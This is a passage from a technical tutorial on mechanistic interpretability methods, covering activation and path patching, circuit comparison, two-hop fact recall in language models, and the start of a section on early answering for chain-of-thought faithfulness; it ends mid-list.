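Patching between contexts, like averaging, has to match tokens by their role. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, handles inputs of different lengths by copying activations position by position from the start until the shorter input ends. With a travel story, this would replace the bare question's activations with those from the story's opening words. The activation for Tokyo might never be copied to the position of Paris, and the step would then seem not to transfer.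 David and Fomin align names of different lengths at their last tokens, which works better when the last token's activation represents the complete name.

A patch can also succeed because it carries the final answer. Near the end of the network, the activation at the last token already encodes "yen", so copying it changes the answer whether or not the model used the country. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying the last layer's output at this token always has the same effect as replacing the whole input. Copying every position of one layer between prompts of equal length also has this effect. An effect of 1 in either case shows that the code works, but isn't evidence that the model used the step.

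At the other extreme, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) patches the last token at early layers, where it predicts no transfer, and finds that the donor's answer never appears. If an early patch at the last token transfers the answer in the currency test, the experimenter should check for an error or an unintended difference between the prompts.

Asking a different question in the donor prompt can show whether a patch carries the country or the answer. Suppose the donor prompt asks which language people speak in Tokyo's country. If a patch into the Paris currency question produces "yen", it carried the country, whereas "Japanese" means it carried the donor's answer. The word "language" must come before the patched token in the donor prompt, or the activation there won't contain that answer.

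Multiple-choice questions add another possible confusion, because an activation may carry the letter of the right option. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) tests for letter and content information separately by changing either the letter of the correct option or its content. In the currency test, the yen could be option B in the donor question and option D in the receiving question. A patch that carries the country should lead to D, while one that carries only the letter should lead to B. Path patching, which restricts the copy to one connection, can then help show how the information reaches the output.

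### Copying only part of an activation

A whole activation carries much more than the country, so researchers often copy only a subspace, as Huang and colleagues did. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that copying a subspace can produce the predicted answer through a hidden pathway.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and it computes the output as

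y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The first unit changes with the input but cannot affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*. Only the third carries the input to the output. Suppose the donor input is 5 and the receiving input is 1.

| What is copied | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
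| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction halfway between the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the runs differ along the chosen direction because of the first unit. The patch writes part of that difference into the second unit, which changes the output. The patch gives the same answer as copying the third unit, although neither of the first two units normally carries the input to the output.

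Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary sentences. They used DAS to find a direction that carries the position of the right name, first in a feed-forward block that earlier research had found unimportant for this task, then in the residual stream. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100%, the right name's logit is on average no higher than the wrong name's.

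| What is copied | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The *disconnected part* is the part that the feed-forward block's output weights map to zero. The block has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. Removing this part eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward block but little of it in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward direction is an illusion and that the residual-stream direction represents the name's position as the model uses it. They recommend this check and consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

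*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. It attributes the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The three-unit example shows why the definition is difficult. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of the hidden layer can make the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the input, but they reply that in their language-model examples, such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the network.

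Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a way to measure the problem without settling that dispute. They prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole. So if the learned direction in the feed-forward block contributes 46.7% and the whole contributes −8%, the rest must contribute about −55%. Copying the direction alone can shift the answer, but when the whole activation is copied, the rest cancels that effect.

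Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of this excess to the training objective. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect on the predicted answer. Just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, this produced a direction that moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation did. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input. With the usual objective, DAS also found effects at sites inside the network where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. In a transfer test, it could therefore make an unused step appear to still affect the answer.

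For this reason, an experimenter should also copy the whole activation at the same site. If copying the learned direction works but copying the whole activation doesn't, the result doesn't yet show that the model uses the step. The subspace should come from the old context and stay fixed, because retraining it on the new context could create an effect there. However, a fixed subspace may miss a value that the model represents differently in the new context. Huang and colleagues kept theirs fixed but trained it with cross-entropy, so their successful swaps alone could overstate the variable's role. Their correctness predictions are stronger evidence, because they depend on differences between questions left out of DAS training.

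## Tracing the route from the step to the output

Suppose that replacing France with Japan changes the answer to the yen both on bare questions and after a travel story. Later layers then respond to the country in both contexts, but they may not be the same layers. After a story, the component that normally turns a country into its currency might not respond to the country, while another part of the network does. *Path patching* can test whether the same component is used in both contexts, because it changes what one component sends to another without changing the sender's other connections.

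### Running a path patch

The experimenter chooses a sender, such as an attention head that writes the country, and a reader, such as the component that uses the country on bare questions. (Papers usually call the reader the "receiver".) The procedure comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) and takes four runs:

1. Run the Tokyo question and save the activations.
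2. Run the Paris question and save the activations.
3. Run the Paris question again, but give the sender its output from the Tokyo run. Hold all other attention heads at their Paris outputs, so that the change can't spread through them. Save the input that now reaches the reader.
4. Run the Paris question once more with the sender back to normal. Give the reader the saved input and let everything after it run as usual.

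Any change in the answer must have passed from the sender to the reader.

```
               ┌────► old reader ────┐
country step ──┤                     ├────► answer
  (sender)     └────► new route ─────┘
```

The table gives invented normalised effects for three cases.

| What receives the Tokyo value | Bare question | After a story, old route | After a story, new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything after the step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
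| Only the old reader | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Everything except the old reader | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Ordinary activation patching gives only the first row, so it can't separate the last two cases. The third row is worth measuring as well as the second, because if neither the old reader nor anything else has an effect, the step has stopped affecting the answer. In real networks the second and third rows need not add up to the first, because the routes can interact.

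In the third run, Wang and colleagues held only the attention heads fixed and let the feed-forward blocks change, so their "direct" paths include paths through feed-forward blocks. If a feed-forward block turns France into the euro, the experimenter should make that block the reader and hold the other feed-forward blocks fixed too. Components after the reader can still change in the last run, so a backup among them can hide part of the effect.

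### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes the John-and-Mary sentences, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer, Mary, is the indirect object. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads that appears to work in three main steps:

- Duplicate-token heads, at the second "John", detect that the name has appeared before.
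- Inhibition heads, at the end of the sentence, collect this information and steer the next group away from John.
- Name movers copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

They worked backwards from the output. First they treated each head as a sender and the final scores as the reader, which identified the name movers. Next they used as the reader the name movers' *queries*, the vectors that determine where a head attends, and found that four inhibition heads had a large effect through this route. In a third round, they traced the route back from the inhibition heads to the heads that detect the repetition. The donor sentences had the same structure but contained three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

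Further patches showed that the inhibition heads mostly send the position of the name to avoid, and to a lesser extent the name itself. Copying their outputs from a sentence with different names in the same positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Copying them from a sentence with the same names but the first two swapped lowered it to −0.99, so the model favoured John. Outputs from sentences with longer openings worked just as well as the originals (3.57 against 3.56), as long as the distance between the two Johns stayed the same. A step that sends a position could therefore still work after a longer opening but fail when that distance changes.

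If the model removes repeated names, as described, it should make more errors when both Mary and John appear twice. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, GPT-2 small preferred John 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors.

### A circuit that does better than its model

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit itself on such sentences. One variant adds "Mary was happy" before John's gift, and another also adds "Mary sat on a bench". In the first, both names are repeated, so the described algorithm has no unrepeated name to output. In the second, Mary is the most repeated name. They generated 200 prompts for each variant and measured how strongly the whole model and the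 isolated circuit favoured Mary over John.

| Logit difference | Original | Mary twice | Mary three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Old circuit alone | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| New circuit alone | – | 1.621 | 0.974 |

The model got worse with each extra "Mary", but the isolated circuit meant to explain it hardly did. On the last variant, the circuit scored 2.6 times as high as the model.

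This happened because researchers isolate a circuit by mean-ablating every path outside it. The original sentences repeat only John, so the old circuit contains paths from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from any other word. When Mary is repeated too, the whole model detects both repetitions, and Mary's repetition pushes it towards suppressing Mary, the right answer. Isolating the circuit removes the information about Mary's repetition, so the circuit detects only John's and always suppresses John, the wrong answer.

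In the whole model, one inhibition head attended about equally to the second John and the second Mary, but in the isolated circuit it attended more than twice as much to John. Most other heads in the circuit had nearly the same attention patterns as on the original sentences, so someone checking only those patterns could have concluded that the algorithm still worked as described.

Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits the model uses on the new sentences. They restored the paths from the repeated Marys, which added 10 connections to the original 110 for the first variant and 20 for the second. Both new circuits contain the same 26 heads as the old one, and 92% and 85% of their connections, respectively, come from it. Some of this overlap follows from the method, because the search started from the old circuit and added to it. But path patching across the rest of the model also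 identified the same heads, which is better evidence that the model reuses them.

A new circuit can share most of its connections with the old one and still behave very differently. The 10 added connections make up only 8% of the first new circuit, yet they lower its logit difference by 1.1. This circuit matches the whole model only slightly better than the old one did, with an error of 0.50 instead of 0.60. On the second variant, the error falls much more, from 1.95 to 0.25.

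The shared heads don't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names either. Both the model and the new circuit did better when Mary came first in the sentence. Nainani and colleagues traced this to an early head that mostly attends to whichever name comes first, but they left the full mechanism for later work.

Path patching in the whole model is more informative than the overlap or the isolated circuit's success, neither of which shows that a step works the same way in the whole model. On the first variant, the path from the second "John" to the inhibition heads still helped the model choose Mary, while the path from the second "Mary" through the same heads worked against that choice. Detecting John's repetition therefore still affects the output in the new context, but the signal from Mary's repetition now opposes that effect.

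An experimenter can also remove the same heads from both the circuit and the model and compare the results. Wang and colleagues did this on the original sentences and found that the circuit was incomplete even there. Removing random sets of heads gave similar results in both, but sets chosen to maximise the disagreement produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference.

### The same heads in a different task

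In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found a similar circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and asked whether the model uses it for another task, Colored Objects. In this task, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

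Path patching identified 32 important heads across the two tasks, 25 of which were common to both. The same heads detected repeated words and copied the answer in both tasks, but the inhibition heads had no useful effect on Colored Objects. There, three other heads passed information about which object the question referred to on to the name movers. Blocking these three heads' attention to the question reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to guessing among three colours.

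The inhibition heads were still active, but they attended to the colours in the question without singling out the wrong ones. Replacing their signal to the name movers with one from another prompt raised the logit difference by 1–3%, so their normal signal was slightly harmful. Someone who looked only at their activity could have concluded that the step was working.

Merullo and colleagues then forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours. Three were inhibition heads, and the fourth was a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

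| Heads forced to look at the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| The head that lowers scores directly | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The name movers also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the original circuit. So the route from the inhibition heads to the name movers still worked, but the model wasn't sending a useful signal through it. The experimenters had to supply the information about which colours were wrong, so the 93.7% doesn't measure what the model could do by itself. Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about the object arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use, much like the true sum in Bertolazzi and colleagues' study.

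Before comparing circuits in GPT-2 small and larger models, researchers need to agree on how well GPT-2 small performs the indirect-object task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that it prefers the right name only 57% of the time, whereas Wang and colleagues report 99.3%. Because of the low result, the 2026 paper instead studies three models with about a billion active parameters. Until someone explains the gap, it is risky to attribute a different circuit in a larger model to size.

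### Comparing circuits across contexts

Comparing circuits is easier to automate than tracing each step. The usual measure of overlap, the *Jaccard index*, divides the number of components shared by two circuits by the number found in at least one of them. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models solved the same addition and subtraction problems in digits and in words. Each circuit consisted of the 1% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores.

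| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

These overlaps are small but above chance, since two random sets of this size would have an overlap of only about 0.005. Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English and Spanish, though the trend in Italian was not statistically significant. On individual problems, a model that barely used its digit circuit almost always failed, but one that used it strongly could still get the answer wrong.

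Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found that five models with up to eight billion parameters used similar circuits for arithmetic in digits and in words. Their results may differ from those of de Varda and colleagues, who compared single neurons, partly because they compared connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Models can send information between the same blocks while using different neurons inside them. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that the overlap between three formats also depended on circuit size, first rising and then falling as the circuits grew to include more neurons. Comparing overlaps therefore requires the same type of component and the same cutoff for including components in both contexts.

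Kisako and colleagues also measured whether one task's circuit can perform another task. On a question from task A, they kept the connections from task B's circuit and replaced all others with their values on an altered version of the question. This test gives more information about function than overlap does, but it again isolates the circuit, so it can produce the kind of false success that Nainani and colleagues found.

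Circuits with low overlap can still share a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models copying sequences of common or rare words. The circuits differed in structure, but in models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of their performance. Circuits can also vary within what looks like one context. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every indirect-object prompt and found that the circuits formed groups by prompt format. To allow for this variation, an experimenter can split the old context in half, find a circuit in each half, and use the overlap between the two circuits as the baseline for the new context.

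Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares circuits without choosing a cutoff for each one. Sun scores every connection by how much performance changes when it is removed, then calculates the rank correlation between the scores for two subtasks. A high correlation means roughly the same connections matter most in both. For Gemma-2-2B, the subtasks were 64 kinds of addition, with one to eight digits in each number.

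Additions with a longer first number and additions with a longer second number formed separate groups, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum. Swapping the numbers changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 points in some cases. This fits the idea that the model hasn't learned one procedure for all additions, but it doesn't show that the change in circuits caused the change in accuracy. The correlation also gives thousands of unimportant connections as much weight as the few that matter, so noise in the unimportant connections' scores could make a stable step look unstable.

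Using the same circuit in a new context isn't always better. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" doesn't change its value, so a model should be able to evaluate it in the same way. If the expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the order of evaluation, so a model may need a different circuit to handle them correctly. Sun found that phi-1.5 changed circuits when parentheses were added to either kind of expression, but its accuracy fell much more on those with only "not".

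A more direct test of transfer is to find the components in the old context and then remove the same ones in the new context. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using prompts of repeated letters, where the number of each letter affected the answer. They then tested those heads on English questions about which of two states, such as open or closed, had more reports supporting it. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Selecting new heads for the English questions could have shown only that both tasks have important heads, not that the old ones still mattered.

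### The cost and errors of gradient approximations

The compute needed for exact path patching grows quickly with the number of heads. The CountDown model has 576 heads in 36 layers, which gives 161,280 pairs of heads in different layers. Testing every pair of heads on 200 pairs of prompts, with two runs per test, would take about 65 million runs.

Researchers therefore often estimate the effects with *attribution patching*. The gradient measures how much the output changes per small change in the reader's input. Multiplying it by the difference between the sender's outputs in the two runs estimates the patch's effect. Sun notes that scoring every connection takes two forward passes and one backward pass, up to a constant factor.

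The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole change. Suppose the reader's output is 0 until the sender's value s reaches 2, and s − 2 after that. Suppose also that s is 4 in the donor run, and that in the receiving run it is 2.5 for a bare question and 1 after a travel story.

| Context | True effect of the patch | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 1.5 | 1.5 |
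| After a story | 2 | 0 |

The patch has a larger effect after the story, but the estimate is zero because the slope at s = 1 is zero. An experimenter who relied on the estimate would conclude that the step had stopped affecting the output.

Kisako and colleagues used a version that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With five evenly spaced points starting at s = 1, the estimate after the story would be 1.8, much closer to the true value. But in a real network, moving between the inputs also changes many other activations, so the average for one connection may still be wrong.

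Attribution patching can also mislead because it usually measures the preference for the correct answer. In a new context where the model is mostly wrong, this can identify components that would produce the right answer instead of those behind the model's actual answer. De Varda and colleagues therefore used the model's own answers to each problem and to a version with the plus and minus signs swapped. They also confirmed with real patches that the digit circuit's effect predicted whether the model solved a problem.

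For a transfer test, gradient scores are most useful for choosing which connections to examine. The experimenter should then run exact path patches on the chosen connections in both contexts, along with a random sample of those that scored low in the new context. If some of the low-scoring connections have large effects, the gradient approximation has missed part of the route.

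## A worked case: two-step fact recall on facts never combined in training

The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" should continue with "Austin". This answer requires two facts, or *hops*: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is the *bridge entity*, which connects the two facts but appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

A model can learn two facts from separate texts. The old context is then a question about one fact, such as which state contains Dallas, and the new context is a question that combines that fact with another it never appeared with in training. If the model answers the new question without writing out its reasoning, it must either compute Texas in its activations or answer without that step.

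Models often fail to combine two facts even when they can recall each one. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on a benchmark of multi-step questions. On the two-hop questions whose separate facts the model recalled correctly, GPT-J-6B got 56% wrong and Llama 3 8B got 41% wrong. Newer models also miss many two-hop questions when they answer without written reasoning. In a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 31% correctly.

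### Filtering out shortcuts

Many texts mention both Dallas and Austin, so a model may link them directly. A correct answer would then be no evidence that it used Texas as an intermediate step. So experimenters try to remove such questions before looking inside the network.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, did this by leaving out parts of the question. They shortened "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" to "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they dropped the question. This removed 10–14% of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model. For Dallas, the shortened versions would be "The capital of the state is" and "The capital of Dallas is".

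This filter can wrongly discard some questions and wrongly keep others. If a model answers "Austin" to "The capital of Dallas is" because it retrieves Texas anyway, the filter discards a question where the bridge matters. It also keeps a question that the model answers from a memorised link, if that link only works with the full wording.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, instead excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. The Dallas question would almost certainly fail this test. One of Redwood Research's questions is which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. It is more likely to pass, because few texts connect Tesla with the answer, radon.

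Even this filter can't exclude every direct route. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that models tend to skip the bridge when adding roughly the same vector to each input's word vector leads to its answer. If this worked for cities and their state capitals, a model could answer for a city it had never seen paired with its state's capital.

Invented facts give the experimenter the most control. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

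### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested the Dallas question on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To read its activations, they trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, made of 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. The test had three parts:

1. **Read the bridge.** On the Dallas prompt, features for Texas were active. The connections between features suggested a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut.
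2. **Replace it.** The same analysis of a prompt about Oakland identified features for California. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones.
3. **Check the answer.** The model now answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features mostly unchanged. We would expect these results if the model finds the state and the type of answer separately and then combines them.

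"Sacramento" is a specific predicted answer, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. But the intervention was strong, because Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value rather than to zero. The swap therefore shows that later layers respond to the state, but not how much the answer normally depends on Texas rather than on the shortcut. To estimate that better, one could copy the activation from the Oakland run at its natural strength and measure the Austin logit minus the Sacramento logit.

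One prompt also can't show how common this is. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar test on 50 two-hop prompts and three newer models. The method computes a vector for each word by averaging, over many texts, how a small change in an activation affects the model's chance of producing that word now or later. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the activation's components along the vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across all prompts, the answer implied by the swap ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

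The "spider" vector might partly contain the answer, 8, in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the vectors for the answers. The bridge swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that later layers were still turning the animal into a number. The unsuccessful swaps are harder to interpret because the model may have used a shortcut, or the vector may have captured only part of the bridge.

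Another experiment in the same paper shows that the role of an intermediate result can depend on the task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name could be read from the activations about equally well in both tasks, but the swap changed the output only when the model had to recall a further fact. The model could still have used another representation of the language to continue the text.

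### Facts that never served as a second hop

With a commercial model, outsiders can rarely tell which facts the training data combined. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts. They generated 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random relations to other entities, making 40,000 facts. They then divided the facts into two groups:

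- The *familiar* facts, 95% of the total, appeared in training both alone and in two-hop questions.
- The *held-out* facts, the other 5%, appeared in training only alone.

The model could therefore learn every fact, but it never saw a held-out fact in a two-hop question. Wang and colleagues also reserved some combinations of familiar facts for testing.

| Two-hop questions | Accuracy after about 14,000 steps | Accuracy after about 50 times as much training |
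|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | over 99% | over 99% |
| New combinations of familiar facts | at most 9.2% | almost 100% |
| Combinations of held-out facts | 0% | 0% |

The late improvement in the second row is an example of *grokking*, in which a model starts to generalise long after fitting its training data. The third row was still at zero after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by the number of facts the model must store. With 7.2 two-hop training questions for each familiar fact, memorising everything takes about 314,000 entries (40,000 single facts and roughly 274,000 two-hop answers). A network that looks up one fact and then the other needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 entries. Training tends to favour the smaller solution eventually, partly because it penalises large weights. Increasing the number of two-hop questions per fact sped up the switch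 to two-step lookup, but adding entities at the same ratio did not.

The researchers applied the logit lens and causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to the eight-layer model on 300 of the training questions. With the lens, they could read the bridge by layer 5 at the token for the first relation, even before the model began to generalise. But at that stage, replacing the activation there with one from a question with a different first relation rarely changed the answer. After grokking, this replacement changed the answer much more often.

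During this period, the bridge stayed readable while its effect on the answer grew. However, the patching measure counted any change in the answer, not only a change to the answer the new bridge implied.

### Why the second hop fails

Wang and colleagues found the bridge and the second relation in layer 5 on held-out questions, just as they had on familiar ones. The first hop had therefore succeeded, and the failure came later.

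Suppose "The capital of Texas is Austin" is a held-out fact. When a question tests this fact alone, the word "Texas" is in the prompt, and the model can look up Austin in its lower layers. In the Dallas question, the model uses those layers to find Texas. Layers 6 to 8 then receive Texas and the relation "capital", but they need their own copy of the fact to produce Austin. Training leads them to store that copy only if the fact appears as a second hop. This fact never did, so the upper layers lack the copy they need even though they have the bridge, Texas.

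Replacing Texas with Ohio in the upper layers could test this explanation. If Ohio's capital was a familiar fact, the swap should produce "Columbus". That result would mean that the route from the bridge to the answer works and only the fact about Texas is missing.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare two entities, for instance to decide which of two people is younger, and these models succeeded on held-out facts. The two ages don't depend on each other, so the lower layers can look them up in parallel at separate tokens. The upper layers only have to compare the ages, which they learned to do from the familiar facts, so the held-out facts don't have to be available there.

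In the two-hop experiment, both facts in a test question came from the same group. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations of groups in a similar model.

| First hop | Second hop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | Reaches perfect accuracy |
| Held-out | Familiar | Improves later in training |
| Familiar | Held-out | Stays near chance |
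| Held-out | Held-out | Stays near chance |

The results depend mainly on the second hop. In *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), the researchers removed particular facts from the second hop of all training questions. The model failed on test questions that needed those facts in the second hop, even though it had seen them in other positions.

Zhang and colleagues also studied how a model learns to answer questions with a held-out first hop. They copied the bridge's activation from a one-step question into a two-hop question with the same bridge, as if copying Texas from a question about Houston into one about Dallas. Because the bridge is the same, the answer should not change. The answer would also stay the same if the model ignored that activation, so they separately replaced it with noise, which lowered accuracy. Early in training, the copies often changed the answer.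 Copies from familiar facts began to preserve it as the model improved on new combinations of familiar facts. Copies from held-out facts began to do so later, as the model improved on questions with a held-out first hop. The later layers therefore seem to need the bridge in a consistent form, whichever fact produced it.

In the most informative experiment on the second hop, Zhang and colleagues further trained only the upper layers on the held-out facts, giving those layers activations for the entity and relation instead of words. This training included no two-hop questions, yet accuracy on the two failing combinations rose substantially. In another version, the lower and upper halves of the network shared weights, so both could use the same facts, and the model generalised on all four combinations. Wang and colleagues had also improved accuracy on held-out facts by sharing weights between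 layers.

Missing copies of facts can't explain every failure. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the necessary information in the prompt: three people's birth years, and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them. Transformers with eight billion parameters answered about 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

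### Moving a late bridge back

Large language models are trained on many facts in many combinations, so their upper layers probably hold more second-hop facts than the upper layers of the small transformers do. Biran and colleagues proposed that these models sometimes fail because they compute the bridge too late, when the remaining layers don't contain the fact needed for the second hop.

One study examined questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own. To find the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first hop, the researchers used Patchscopes. This method copies an activation into another prompt that leads the model to describe the entity the activation represents. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity was first readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. Two of the six models showed a small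 difference in the opposite direction.

They then tested their idea by *back-patching*. They saved an activation from a later layer, ran the same question again, and wrote the activation into an earlier layer at the same token so that the earlier layers could use the bridge. Bertolazzi and colleagues did much the same when they moved a sum from layer 22 to layer 1. The table shows how many failures at least one back-patch corrected.

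| Model | Patch at the end of the first hop | Patch at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

These figures are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as rescued if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs and one with 80 layers has 3,160, so some rescues may have happened by chance. Back-patching also "preserved" every answer that was already correct, which is unsurprising because, under the same rule, only one pair had to leave each answer intact. A fairer test would choose the layers on one set of questions and apply them to another, and would use activations from unrelated questions as a control.

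Even a genuine rescue may not mean that the bridge arrived late, because the extra computation from back-patching could also help with a weak first hop. At the end of the first hop, the successful patches came mostly from low layers, where the model was still finding the bridge. At the last token, they came mostly from upper layers, where the activation may already have held a weak version of the answer. As in the currency test, a donor question with a different bridge and a different second hop would show whether the patch carries the bridge or the donor's answer.

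### Answers that appear before the bridge

On the ordered account, the bridge should become readable before the answer. Liu and colleagues found this in two-hop questions but not always in longer ones. Using Patchscopes on Llama 3 8B, they could first read the answer to four-hop questions at layer 4.2 on average (at the last token) and the first bridge at layer 5.6 (at the starting entity's token). They suggest that the model recalls likely answers from the whole question while it is still working through the separate facts.

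This evidence against the use of the bridge is weaker than it may seem. A question that ends by asking for a country makes some countries likely before the model has worked anything out, so an answer that is readable early could be a guess. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that Patchscopes is noisy in early layers, although the four-hop result for Llama remained after they tried to filter out the noise.

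Their interventions suggest that early guesses matter more in some models than in others. In GPT-J, disturbing early activations near the end of the question lowered the probability of the correct answer more than disturbing those at the starting entity, especially for questions with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, the starting entity mattered much more. These tests measured only the drop in probability, so they can't show whether the model would have followed a different bridge to a different answer.

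The model may also hold more than one possible bridge. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) found that middle layers represent a set of potential intermediate answers. If Texas is only the strongest of several candidates, removing it may leave others that still affect the output.

Some computations follow the expected order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the method from *Verbalizable Representations* found 21, then 42, then 49. Patching confirmed that these values affected the result at the same depths. The order is less certain for fact recall, so it is safer to swap the bridge over several ranges of layers than to choose one layer where the bridge is expected.

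## Cutting a written chain of reasoning short

When a model writes out its reasoning, the step under test may be a sentence such as "Paris is in France." An experimenter can remove that sentence by ending the text just before it and asking for the answer immediately. This test, called *early answering*, also works on a commercial model if users can see and edit its chain of thought.

### Forcing an answer after each sentence

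Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the test on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Let the model write its chain of thought and record its answer.
2. Cut the chain after every sentence, and once before the first, which leaves no reasoning at all.
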